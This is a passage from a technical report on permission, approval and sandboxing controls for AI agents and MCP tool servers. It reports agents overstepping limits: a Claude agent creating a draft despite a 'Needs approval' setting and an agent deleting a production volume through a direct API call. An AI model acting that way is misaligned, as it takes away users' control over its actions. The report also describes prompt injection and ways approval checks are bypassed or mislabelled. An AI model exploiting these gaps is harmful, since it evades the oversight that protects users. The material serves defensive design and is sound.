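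AWS also warns that its own gateway does not block unlisted calls by itself. Any agent that can reach the gateway can use a tool as soon as an administrator adds it, unless another layer blocks the call, such as policies that forbid everything they don't explicitly permit. For developers' machines, AWS recommends an approved list that hosts fetch at startup and then typically every 24 hours. Hosts stop any server that is removed from the list, so withdrawing approval may take about a day to reach everyone.

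Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the one it released in April 2026, includes both a gateway and a scoring system. The gateway makes five checks, as Microsoft's *Adding Governance and Trust to MCP Servers* sets out, and stops at the first failure:

1. Is the tool on the deny list?
2. Is it on the allow list, if that list has any entries?
3. Do the arguments contain forbidden patterns, such as a credit card number or a shell command?
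4. Has the agent used up its budget of calls?
5. If the tool is marked as sensitive, has a person approved the call?

The gateway also refuses if an unexpected error occurs during these checks, so in this respect it fails closed. But if its allowlist is empty, the second check has no effect. In Copilot's settings, an empty allowlist blocks every server, so an administrator who clears the list as a precaution gets opposite results in the two products, even though the same company is involved in both.

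The toolkit's scoring system rates agents from 0 to 1,000. A new agent starts at 500, gains 10 points on one component for a success and loses 20 on another for a failure. In Microsoft's sample configuration, an agent needs 800 to write files and 300 to use an unlisted tool. A new agent would therefore pass the score check for any unlisted tool. The score measures how reliably an agent has worked so far, which is weak evidence of whether the user wants the next call. A separate scanner stores hashes of a tool's description and parameters and reports later changes.

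### What the developer's machine remembers

A team may put a settings file listing servers in its project's repository so that everyone gets the same tools. Someone who downloads a stranger's project therefore also gets the servers the stranger chose, and the host must determine whether to start them.

Claude Code asks the developer to approve a project's servers when it runs interactively. It ignores approvals stored in the repository itself until the developer has marked the folder as trusted. When Claude Code runs unattended, it can't show the approval prompt, and according to Anthropic it loads the project's servers without asking. An administrator or developer who wants to keep a server out has to block it explicitly.

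VS Code prompts the developer only about whether to trust the folder. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that once the developer trusts it, the servers in the folder's settings files can start without another prompt.

Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, keeps a list of trusted folders in a file called `trusted_folders.toml`. In an untrusted folder, it ignores the project's settings, including its servers. Unlike Claude Code, it fails closed when it runs unattended. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, it then never asks whether to trust a folder. It still ignores an untrusted project's settings unless the person who started it added a flag, and it refuses every tool call that would normally need approval unless another flag approves them all.

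Trusting a folder is convenient but crude, because a colleague's next change to the settings file may add a server. Mistral and Microsoft tell developers to review such changes themselves. Mistral's trust dialog lists the files it found but doesn't analyse them.

Vibe has the settings "always", "ask" and "never" for individual tools. When prompted, a developer can allow the call once, allow the tool for the rest of the session, allow it always, or refuse. Vibe stores the decision under the server's name followed by the tool's name, such as `fetch_server_get`. This key doesn't include the server's address, so a standing permission would presumably carry over if someone edited the settings to point `fetch_server` at another server.

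Withdrawing trust can take more than one step. In VS Code, an approval for "this session" still applies if the developer closes the window and later resumes the session. When a developer removes a remote server from Claude Code, the program deletes its copy of the access tokens but doesn't revoke them at the service that issued them. To revoke them, where the service supports it, the developer must run a logout command before removing the server.

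The following table compares these systems. It gives the date of the documentation or test because the products change from month to month. For example, VS Code versions 1.142 to 1.147 introduced most of the exceptions above.

| System | Who writes the entry | What identifies the endpoint | Server or tool | Unlisted endpoint | Withdrawing trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry (30 Nov 2026) | The publisher | A name under a verified account or domain | Server | No effect on calls | Maintainers delete the entry; installed copies remain |
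| ERC-8257 (draft, 17 Apr 2026) | The tool's creator | An entry number on one chain and registry, with a manifest hash | Tool | No effect on calls | Creator removes or suspends it |
| Claude Code, organisation's lists (25 Nov 2026) | Administrator, and users unless locked out | Address, exact command or name | Server; separate rules cover tools | Blocked if an allowlist exists | Denylist, checked when a server loads or reconnects |
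| VS Code with Copilot, organisation's lists (19 Nov 2026) | Administrator | Address, exact command or name | Server | Blocked if an allowlist exists | Deny rule or removal from the allowlist |
| AWS guidance (undated) | The organisation | Tool or server, with approved version | Both | Refused if a default-deny policy is in place | Removal, typically noticed within 24 hours |
| Microsoft's toolkit, gateway (undated) | Whoever runs the gateway | Tool name | Tool | Refused if the allow list has entries | Edit the lists |
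| Claude Code, local (undated) | The developer | Server's name within a project | Server; separate rules cover tools | Asks if interactive, loads if unattended | Reset command or block list |
| VS Code, local (2 Dec 2026) | The developer | Folder, for project servers | Both | Project's servers start once the folder is trusted | Approval manager |
| Mistral Vibe (undated) | The developer | Folder; server and tool name | Both | Ignored if it comes from an untrusted folder | Edit the folder list, effective at next start |
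| Codex, automatic review (June 2026) | The developer | The session | All tools together | No separate treatment | Switch it off |

### An example with an issue tracker

Suppose a company has an issue tracker whose MCP server offers `search_issues`, `add_comment` and `delete_issue`. The company wants agents to search without asking, ask before they comment, and never delete anything. Its developers use Vibe, and it runs Microsoft's gateway in front of the tracker.

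The company first has to make the tracker's MCP server reachable only through the gateway. Otherwise a developer can add the server's own address to Vibe and bypass every rule. The company then puts `search_issues` and `add_comment` on the gateway's allow list, `delete_issue` on its deny list, and `add_comment` on its list of sensitive tools. `add_comment` has to be on two lists because the gateway checks the allow list before it requests approval. If the tracker later adds a `close_all_issues` tool, the gateway will block it without any new rule because it isn't on the allow list.

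Each developer also has settings in Vibe. A call must pass both sets of rules, so the stricter one prevails. If ALLOW counts as less strict than ASK, and ASK as less strict than DENY, the combined decision is

$$\theta = \max(\theta_{\text{organisation}}, \theta_{\text{developer}}).$$

If a developer tires of the prompts and picks "always allow" for comments, Vibe stops prompting, but the gateway still holds each comment until someone approves it. Permitting deletion in Vibe has no effect, because the gateway blocks it. If both layers require approval for comments, someone has to approve each comment twice, once in Vibe and once wherever the company sends the gateway's approval requests. It makes sense to require approval in only one place, and the gateway is the better place if the company needs to rely on the decision.

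Settings inside a single product don't always combine like this. In VS Code, the allow, ask and deny rules from several sources combine in the strictest direction. For most other settings, the source with the highest priority replaces the rest. Device management comes first, followed by GitHub's servers, a local file and finally the user's own settings. The two methods give different results only when the developer is stricter than the organisation:

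| Tool | Organisation | Developer | Strictest rule wins | Organisation's rule replaces the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_issues` | Allow | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| `add_comment` | Ask | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| `delete_issue` | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |

Replacement is enough to protect the organisation, but it can remove a precaution a developer took deliberately, so the strictest-rule method seems better for tool calls.

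The comment rule is hard to impose through VS Code's policies. Microsoft provides a policy that marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. In the editor's older agent sessions, a person must then approve every call to the tool. In the newer Copilot sessions, the policy only removes the session-wide "Allow all" option, and a saved approval or a model-based reviewer can still let the comment through. Microsoft plans to remove the older sessions by February 2027, so a company that relies on this policy should test it again after the switch.

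In Claude Code, the company could write allow, ask and deny rules for the three tools. According to *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide from the security vendor PromptArmor, an administrator can make the organisation's permission rules the only ones that apply. Anthropic points out that this lock is separate from the one for server lists, so the company needs both. If a developer installs the tracker as part of a plugin, the plugin's name becomes part of the tool's name, so a deny rule that uses the shorter name would probably miss it.

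None of these rules covers an agent that skips the MCP server and sends a deletion request directly to the tracker's web address, as the agent at PocketOS did with Railway. So the company also needs to give its agent a credential that can't delete issues.

### Michael and Roesner's survey

The settings so far mostly let an administrator or a company decide for everyone. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examines how well agents let individual users decide. Its example is a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a user who books through a specialist travel agency, and too lax for one who never wants to share passport details.

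Michael and Roesner started from influential papers, followed the citations and found 30 candidates. They dropped nine that concerned models without tools, set the same policy for every user or described no concrete system. The remaining 21, from 2024 to 2026, are eight peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source program. They classified each by how the user states a policy, how the system turns the policy into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. A system can use several approaches, so the counts for each approach don't add up to 21.

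| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Stating the policy | Plain language (6); a fixed menu such as always, once or never (5); no user input (5); security labels on data (3); structured rules (2); arbitrary code (1) |
| Deriving internal rules | Uses the user's policy as it stands (9); a model predicts the rules from the request or context (7); a model translates the user's policy (4); ordinary code translates it (2); no derivation (1) |
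| Enforcing them | Ordinary code (12); a model writes the enforcement code (4); a model judges each action (3); the user judges each action (3); the tool's provider enforces them (1); none (1) |

Three aims recur in these designs. Twelve systems try to spare the user effort, 11 express policies in a formal language, and 12 enforce them deterministically, meaning that the same call always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully achieves all three, but they list one system, FORGE, under all of them. FORGE's users write policies in plain language, a model translates these into a formal language, and ordinary code enforces them. Either the conclusion is too strong or it depends on a demanding reading of "fully". The model might get the user's meaning wrong when it translates.

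Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Another two learn from users' answers but don't let users undo what was learned. No system comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

Most of the proposals also offer little help against a malicious server. Only six treat third-party tools as a possible adversary. Ten guard against an honest agent that makes mistakes or falls for prompt injection, and six don't define a threat.

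Michael and Roesner then tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a web browser on OpenAI's machines), and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They opened new accounts, connected a test Gmail account or a folder, and gave each agent a task under every available setting. Afterwards they withdrew the permission and tried again.

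They set the creation of email drafts in Claude to "Needs approval" and asked for an email, but Claude created the draft without asking for approval. In the browser's log, the request was tagged as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so no setting guaranteed a prompt every time.

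The log is good evidence that Claude skipped the prompt. Michael and Roesner attribute this to a hidden model-based reviewer, but that is less certain because they couldn't see inside the product and had only Claude's own explanation. The harm here was small because they had asked for the email and it was only a draft. But someone who chooses "Needs approval" may rely on that setting for more serious actions.

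Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission permanently. New sessions started without it, but a user who reopened the old one from the history found the permission still active, despite a warning in the product that suggested otherwise. The only ways found to revoke it were using the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the program.

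Codex has an automatic reviewer that is off by default, and users who turn it on can turn it off at any time. It covers every tool in the session, so a user can't have it approve searches while approving deletions themselves. The ChatGPT chatbot asked before every action that its permissions covered, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. It also refused to send an email whose text resembled a prompt injection. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and opened Gmail there without asking, although the chatbot needed permission to open Gmail.

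Michael and Roesner see a pattern in which users must choose between constant prompts and a reviewer they can barely control. Their tests support this for the five products as of mid-2026. All five came from two companies, and both companies have since replaced the models the products ran on. The commercial agents did better than the research systems in one respect, since most of them let users change a permission after granting it.

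## When should an agent stop and ask?

A host needs a trigger to decide when to prompt, because prompting before every call wears users out and never prompting leaves every decision to the model. A trigger is a fact about a call, available before it runs, that separates calls worth a person's attention from the rest.

### One tool, two arguments

The simplest trigger is the tool's name. Suppose an agent has a tool called `delete_file` and makes these two calls in one session:

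- `delete_file("build/cache.tmp")` removes a temporary file, which the next build will create again.
- `delete_file("/home/ana/thesis.docx")` removes the only copy of a thesis.

A rule based on the tool's name treats deleting a temporary file and deleting Ana's thesis alike. If the rule is to ask, Ana approves dozens of temporary-file deletions and is probably clicking by habit when the thesis comes up. If the rule is to allow, the agent deletes the thesis without asking. Both settings fail because the danger depends on the argument passed to the tool, here the file to be deleted. The problem is worst for a tool that runs any shell command, since its one name covers almost everything the computer can do.

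Hosts can compare arguments too. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, reuses an approval only for an exact match, so it asks again if the command, an argument or the working directory changes. This protects the thesis, but Ana still has to approve each temporary file separately unless the host also accepts a permission for everything under `build/`.

To apply a rule about a tool call's arguments, a host must also determine what those arguments refer to. At PocketOS, a host could have distinguished production from staging only by looking up the volume's identifier first.

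### Testing six triggers

The PocketOS deletion and one experiment are useful tests of the possible triggers. In the experiment, the user asked the agent to delete the note "old draft", and injected text told it to delete "tax records 2025" as well. The answers below about whether each trigger would have produced a prompt are inferences from the published accounts.

| Trigger | PocketOS deletion | Injected note deletion |
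|---|---|---|
| First use of an endpoint | Only if the agent had not contacted Railway before | No, the agent had just used the server to list the notes |
| Declared risk | No, the request bypassed MCP and had no label | Yes, but also for "old draft" |
| The call's arguments | Only with a rule for `volumeDelete` | Only with a rule for that title |
| Irreversibility | Only if the host knew that the API had no undo | Yes, but also for "old draft" |
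| Data leaving a boundary | Yes, if network access needed approval | No |
| Mismatch with the task | Probably, since the task concerned staging | Yes, the user named only one note |

A first-use prompt interrupts the developer only once per endpoint, at the right moment to catch an impostor. It offers no protection after that, and both of these harmful calls went to services the agent had good reason to use.

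Irreversibility is an appealing reason to ask, because Ana hardly needs to approve an action in advance if she can undo it. Codex seems to apply this idea to whole folders. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends free editing in folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and read-only access elsewhere. For other actions, the host often can't determine whether they can be undone. At Railway, for example, the same deletion was reversible through the website but permanent through the API.

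Some actions are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible, even with full information. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is drafting WebMCP, a standard that lets websites offer tools to agents in the browser. In W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), one member said that drafting an email is reversible while sending one is not, then raised the harder case of a calendar invitation sent to other people. The organiser can delete the event, but the guests may have already seen the invitation and changed their plans. The member suggested asking whether other people would notice the action, which may be a better test than whether the software has an undo button.

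A boundary is easier to check, because the operating system can intercept every network connection and file write. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands freely inside its workspace, normally the project's folder. It asks before editing anything outside the workspace or running a command that needs the network. This rule doesn't prevent damage inside the workspace. It also no longer triggers a prompt for network commands once the developer has turned on network access for the whole session, as someone who deploys to Railway all day might.

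A boundary rule can be more precise if it takes into account what has already happened in the session. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A host could treat a session as tainted once the agent has read an outside email or web page, and from then on ask before any call that could send data out. According to Model Context Protocol, this requires information that the current annotations don't provide, such as which tools return untrusted data. Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open in March 2026, and several would supply some of that information.

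A mismatch with the task is the only trigger in the table that separates the requested deletion from the injected one. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners said their decisions about permission requests depended on whether an action fitted the task, along with its scope and risk, how familiar they were with the agent, and the environment it ran in. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

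Detecting a mismatch between a tool call and the user's request requires interpreting the request. Chrome for Developers (2026) suggests that agent developers use a critic, a second model that compares the call's name and arguments with the request. The critic typically doesn't read the untrusted content that may have misled the first model. It can still be wrong, and a vague request such as "tidy up my notes" gives it little to compare the call with. It therefore seems best to use fixed rules for boundaries and known irreversible actions, and to use a mismatch only to add prompts.

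### Rules that use a server's labels

Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, is unusual in deciding from annotations whether to ask; most hosts ignore them. Yao and colleagues traced its default rule in the source code. If $R$, $D$ and $O$ mean that a tool's annotations make it read-only, destructive and open-world (in contact with outside parties), Codex runs a call without asking only if

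$$\lnot D \land (R \lor \lnot O).$$

A tool can run without a prompt only if it is non-destructive and either is read-only or does not interact with external systems. OpenAI adds that a tool explicitly labelled destructive always triggers a prompt, even if the server has also labelled it read-only.

In July 2026, OpenAI added a stricter "writes" mode for apps and MCP tools. As Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, explains, it skips the prompt only for read-only tools. It also removes the options to approve a tool for the session or permanently, so the developer has to approve each write separately. Applied to a notes server, the two rules give these results:

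| Tool | Labels | Default rule | "Writes" mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | Read-only, non-destructive | Runs | Runs |
| `add_note` | Not read-only, non-destructive, closed-world | Runs | Asks |
| `email_note` | Not read-only, non-destructive, open-world | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_note` | Destructive | Asks | Asks |
| Any other tool | None | Asks | Asks |

Sources disagree about the last row of the table under the default rule. Vaughan's comparison of the modes lists unlabelled tools as running without a prompt. Yao and colleagues' reading of the code contradicts this, as does Vaughan's own statement that Codex assumes an unlabelled tool is destructive, so the table follows Yao and colleagues.

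Both rules protect better against damage than against leaks. A web search tool counts as read-only because it changes nothing, so it can run without a confirmation prompt. But a prompt injection could make the agent put private text into the search query, which would send that text to the site's operator.

WebMCP has its own label for risky actions, `consequentialHint`. Chrome for Developers (2026) tells website owners to set it on tools for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first. WebMCP also has `readOnlyHint`, as MCP does, and `untrustedContentHint`, for tools that return text from outsiders, such as user comments.

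The W3C group had doubts about the word "consequential" in May 2026. One member thought developers might apply it too loosely, and several thought "reversible" fit better. Another suggested explaining the risk in the tool's description, where the agent's model would read it. The reply was that the labels are meant for simple software rather than the model, so that the software can filter tools by a fixed rule even if the model has been misled. But a fixed label on a whole tool brings back Ana's problem, because transfers of $5 and $50,000 have the same `consequentialHint`.

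A more basic objection to all these rules is that the server labels its own tools. When MCP's developers reviewed the original proposal, Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. That would be safe, but it would discard useful information. A malicious operator has a motive to label a dangerous tool harmless, but much less of a motive to do the reverse. A label from an untrusted server may therefore add a prompt, but it should not remove one. The host can do this by taking the stricter of its own decision and the one the label implies, just as it would with an organisation's rule and a developer's. For a server on the trust registry, the host can let the label replace its own default.

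Chrome departs from this principle by advising agent builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. On the same page, Chrome warns that websites may hide malicious instructions in their tool definitions, and such a site could also set `readOnlyHint` on a tool that makes changes. Websites are harder to handle than installed servers because an agent may reach a site it has never visited mid-task, without an installation step where someone decided to trust it.

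If every tool on a server is labeled destructive, the user gets so many prompts that they may stop reading them. An attacker could label tools this way on purpose, so a host probably needs to limit how many prompts a single untrusted server can trigger.

### What is a prompt worth?

A simple calculation shows how the stakes, the odds and the person's attention combine. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are assumptions. For a given call, let

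- $p$ be the chance that the call is harmful,
- $d$ the chance that the person stops a harmful call when asked,
- $L$ the loss if a harmful call runs,
- $k$ the cost of the interruption, and
- $G$ the value of the call if it is harmless.

The host has three choices, with these expected costs:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | $pL$ |
| Ask | $k + p(1-d)L$ |
| Refuse | $(1-p)G$ |

Asking is better than allowing if $k + p(1-d)L < pL$, which simplifies to

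$$p \times d \times L > k.$$

Suppose an interruption takes 15 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so $k$ is $0.25, and one call in 10,000 is harmful. Two low rates for $d$, based on experiments with approval prompts, are 0.17 and 0.05. Asking pays off only if the possible loss exceeds about $14,700 at $d = 0.17$, or $50,000 at $d = 0.05$. Few file edits could cost that much, but deleting a production database easily could.

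The threshold depends just as much on the odds, $p$. If the agent has just read a web page that may contain an injection, $p$ might be 1 in 100 instead. The threshold at $d = 0.17$ then drops to about $147, which is a good reason to ask more often in a tainted session.

The calculation also shows how much risk remains after a prompt. With a possible loss of $50,000, $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $d$ at 0.17, the expected cost is $5.00 for allowing the call and $4.40 for asking. If the call is worth less than $4.40 to the developer, refusing it is better than allowing it or asking.

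The test leaves out several things:

- **Prompts affect each other.** Approval fatigue means that every extra prompt may lower $d$ for the next one, so the real cost of asking is higher than $k$.
- **Attackers choose what the person sees.** A call that an attacker has designed to look routine is more likely to be harmful and harder to spot, so an average $d$ is too optimistic for it.
- **People refuse harmless calls.** If Ana wrongly refuses 1% of them and each refusal costs $5, asking costs another $0.05 and the $14,700 threshold rises to about $17,600.
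- **Some losses don't average out.** A small company may not survive a loss that a large one would absorb. The loss may also fall on others, as it did on PocketOS's customers.
- **The loss isn't fixed.** Railway's 48-hour delay reduced $L$ for every deletion without asking anyone anything.

The test's largest weakness is that nobody knows $p$ for a particular call, and a tenfold error in $p$ moves the threshold by the same factor. The test is more useful for comparing kinds of calls than for deciding on a single one.

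### Breaches of isolation

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, applies similar reasoning to coding agents. The agent works in a sandbox, where the operating system limits its access to files and the network. It can mostly work there without prompting the developer, so the remaining prompts concern attempts to reach outside it.

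NVIDIA arranges the rules in four tiers:

1. The organisation blocks access to critical files outside the workspace. No user setting or approval can override this.
2. The agent may read and write inside the workspace without asking, except for configuration files.
3. Specific operations that the work requires, such as reading one particular login key, are on an allowlist.
4. Everything else is blocked unless the user approves it case by case.

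For the last tier, NVIDIA recommends a new approval each time an agent attempts an action that would break the isolation, such as a network connection. It warns that "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." The safety of one connection is weak evidence that the next is safe, because the next may go to a different address or carry different data, and the agent may have read an injected instruction in between.

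Requiring approval each time could easily cause the fatigue that NVIDIA warns about. For example, installing a software package may open many connections. NVIDIA recommends a narrow allowlist of known destinations, so that the user is asked only about unusual connections. Whether this leaves few enough prompts depends on the project, and NVIDIA gives no measurements.

NVIDIA wants some actions blocked without a prompt. The agent must not change its own configuration files, even with the user's approval, so the user has to make any changes by hand. These files can contain hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at certain events, often outside the sandbox. A harmful hook in a shared project would affect everyone who downloads the project. Refusing is the best choice under the calculation above, because $L$ is very large, $d$ is probably low since a line of configuration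 looks innocuous, and $G$ is small since the user can make the edit in a minute.

NVIDIA puts these controls in the operating system because a host can inspect only the call it forwards. If the developer approves a script, the host cannot control the other programs that the script starts, but the sandbox's limits apply to them too.

### Every action, a few checkpoints or the plan?

So far the host has decided about one call at a time. It can also let the agent work for a while and then ask whether the results are right, or ask about the whole plan before the agent starts.

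In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints during long tasks. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When the result looked wrong, people typically went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

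From this pattern Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checkpoints so as to minimise the total expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The expected time to finish the task is

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q_m\left(t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + t_{\text{redo}} + V_{m-1}\right).$$

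$P_{ij}$ is the chance that all the steps in between are correct, $q_m$ is the chance that step $m$ is the first wrong one, and $V_j$ is the shortest expected time to finish from step $j$. The bracket contains the time to find the error, explain the correction and redo the affected steps. Finding the error and redoing the steps take longer when checkpoints are further apart, but explaining the correction takes the same time regardless of the spacing. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the best next checkpoint for each position. Adding checkpoints reduces the time needed to fix each error but increases the time spent on confirmations, and a less accurate agent needs more checkpoints.

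Zhou and colleagues then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming, but less time looking for errors and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Thirty-nine participants preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred the single check.

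The benefit of checkpoints depended heavily on when the agent went wrong. They cut time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

These results support asking during a long task, with some limits. Every pair of trials in the comparison contained a planted error, so the 13.54% is the saving when something goes wrong. For an agent that rarely errs, checkpoints would mostly add time. The participants tried no other schedule, such as a check every four steps, so the experiment can't show that the model's choice of checkpoints caused the gain. The model also accounts only for time, so it assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, but an agent can't recover an only copy that it has deleted. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems add mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

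People's sense of when to check may not be reliable. Participants considered the shopping task trivial and expected few checks, although agents often fail at it. They would therefore find a schedule of checks based on measured error rates excessive, even though it would help them.

The first thing an agent can ask about is its plan. Zhou and colleagues think early errors often come from a badly communicated goal, and a short plan lets the user correct a misunderstanding before any work is lost. But a plan seldom specifies every argument, and agents improvise. The PocketOS agent's plan for its staging task would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume, because the agent tried that only after it hit a credentials problem. Approving a plan is therefore safe only if the host asks again when the agent departs from it.

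The three timings suit different errors, so a host can use all of them in one task. Ana could approve a plan for reorganising her files, check the result after the first folder, and get a prompt before the agent permanently deletes anything.

### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents run unattended, either overnight or in automated pipelines that build and test software, so the host needs a rule for calls that would normally require approval. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex CLI without an interactive user, it refused to delete the note because no one could approve the call. Crush, another coding agent, asks before most calls when a person is present but approves them automatically in unattended runs.

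Refusing is the safer default, but a job that stops at its first unapproved call is of little use, so the developer has to make the decisions beforehand. OpenAI lets developers turn off approval prompts and rely on the sandbox, which can restrict the agent to reading files. A developer can also have Codex reject some kinds of requests automatically and keep prompts for the others, or avoid loading the dangerous tools at all. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode for this last option, and about 17% of its users turn it on, according to Model Context Protocol.

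Vaughan advises against the "writes" mode in pipelines, since nobody can approve the writes, and recommends the more permissive "auto" mode with a sandbox. The job then runs more smoothly, but it depends more on the server's labels while no one is watching. A closed-world, non-destructive label would be enough to let a write through. Relying on those labels is reasonable for a company's own servers but much less so for a stranger's. The sandbox may not help, because a remote server carries out the write on its own machines.

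Sometimes the person is only away from the screen. The agent can then queue the question or send it to a phone, and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The delay should be included in $k$. If the agent stops at two in the morning and the developer answers at eight, the interruption takes six hours of the agent's time as well as 15 seconds of the developer's. Asking may still be worthwhile before an irreversible action.

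The WebMCP draft lets a web page display its own question during a tool call, which works if the user is looking at the page. But people also control browsers from other programs, and some services run browsers with no screen. One participant in a W3C meeting proposed passing the question back through the agent to wherever the user is, similar to MCP's elicitation. A structured request like this could also make it easier to deal with malicious sites that demand the user's attention too often. The group agreed in May 2026 to work out a concrete design.

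## How can an approval be tied to the action that runs?

A confirmation prompt shows the developer a description of a call, and the host then runs the call itself. The approval is worth having only if the two match. They won't match if the description leaves out an argument, such as a second recipient. A short command like `bash setup.sh` may run several hundred lines that the prompt doesn't show. Even a complete description goes out of date if the arguments, the script or the data change between the click and the execution. Researchers have found mismatches of this kind in released agent products, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) recount in *Approve What, Exactly?*

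The two main defences, trusted rendering and approval digests, work best together. In trusted rendering, a program that the agent can't influence writes the prompt from the call, so the person doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary. An approval digest is a hash of the call that the person approved. The host computes it when it asks for approval, computes it again just before running the call, and refuses to run the call if the two differ. Equivalent calls should give the same digest, so the host first puts each call in a standard form, for example with the arguments in a fixed order. A registry uses the same technique to detect changes to a tool definition.

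### Docker's gateway

Docker, a company whose software runs programs in isolated environments, uses a digest in its MCP gateway. An administrator writes rules that permit or forbid calls, and can add the annotation `@requireApproval` to a permit rule. Suppose such a rule covers every tool on an issue tracker that isn't labelled read-only, and an agent calls `add_comment`. Docker's *MCP access policies* describes what happens next:

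1. The gateway evaluates the policy. It refuses the call if a forbid rule matches or no permit rule does. If an ordinary permit and an annotated one both match, the gateway asks for approval.
2. The gateway sends an elicitation to the host session that made the call. The question names the server and gives the administrator's reason, such as "non-read-only tool call".
3. The person confirms or declines.
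4. After a confirmation, the gateway evaluates the policy again, this time with a digest that ties the answer to the request it evaluated in step 1.
5. If the policy still allows the request and nothing in it has changed, the gateway forwards it to the tracker. Otherwise it refuses.

If the text of the comment changed after the person confirmed, the gateway would refuse the call. It also refuses if the host can't display the question, if the person declines, or if the elicitation fails with an error. Each confirmation covers one request, so a second comment needs a new prompt.

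Step 2 is the weak point because the prompt doesn't include the raw arguments. The person approves a comment without seeing its text, and the digest then protects a request that the person never read. Docker also warns that an unattended host can answer the prompt automatically, and recommends a forbid rule for anything that must never run.

An administrator can make up for part of this with rules about arguments. Docker's *MCP policy reference* gives the example of permitting `approve_expense` only for amounts up to 500. It's safer to write such limits as permit rules than as forbid rules, because neither kind matches if the amount is missing or malformed. The call is then denied if it depends on the permit rule, whereas a forbid rule that doesn't match won't block it.

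Docker's documentation describes the gateway sending the host a question in the middle of a call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that the July 2026 revision of MCP retires this method. The host now repeats the call with the answer, and the server can link the two calls by issuing a token that the host sends back. Servers must treat the returned token as if an attacker controlled it, so the official Python toolkit seals each token and verifies it on return, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. A server that puts a digest of the original call in the token could detect whether the repeated call has different arguments.

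### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines the property that Docker's gateway only partly has. A system has consent integrity if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

1. A trusted program outside the agent writes the description, and it works from the action, not from the agent's account of it.
2. The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as network destinations, access to passwords, irreversible deletion and writes outside the workspace.
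3. The agent can't draw over the prompt or answer it.
4. No other action runs under the approval.

The second condition can't be fully met, because no program can work out what every command will do. Weng therefore also defines a weaker version, in which the system must apply the label "uninspectable" to anything it can't classify and never present it as safe.

When a short command runs a long script, Weng's prototype reads the script. For `python3 deploy.py`, it opens the file and checks for actions such as starting other programs or contacting the network. If it can't determine the script's effects, it labels the command uninspectable. It also records where files came from. The agent can write a harmless script and run it without a prompt, but running a downloaded file triggers a warning that the code came from the network.

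The prototype includes the analysis, the description and a digest check, which rejected all three swapped actions in Weng's test. It doesn't include the third condition or anything that forces the agent's actions through the checker. Weng assumes both. An agent that found another way to run commands would bypass every check.

Weng tested the analysis on two public collections of commands. The first has 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90.0% of them and passed the rest as harmless. It labelled about two-thirds of the flagged commands only as uninspectable, so the developer would have learned little about the danger. The second has 28,798 examples of normal use. The prototype labelled 87.0% of these uninspectable and let only 4.1% run without a prompt.

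Both errors depend on the list of trusted programs, which is in effect a small trust registry. Every missed misuse went through a program on the list, and most of the unnecessary prompts came from programs that weren't on it. Lengthening the list reduces the prompts but lets more misuse through. The 87.0% figure probably overstates the burden of prompts in practice, because the examples cover 6,503 programs and a typical developer's agent uses far fewer. Prompts are still the main burden of this design, since the analysis itself takes an average of 0.056 milliseconds.

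### Effect binding and trusted rendering

Kodathala and colleagues go further by moving the approval off the agent's machine. Their gateway, ASU (for "Agent Step-Up"), turns each call into a descriptor $\Delta$, a structured record of the tool, its arguments, everyone and everything it affects, the user, the session and the expiry time. The digest is

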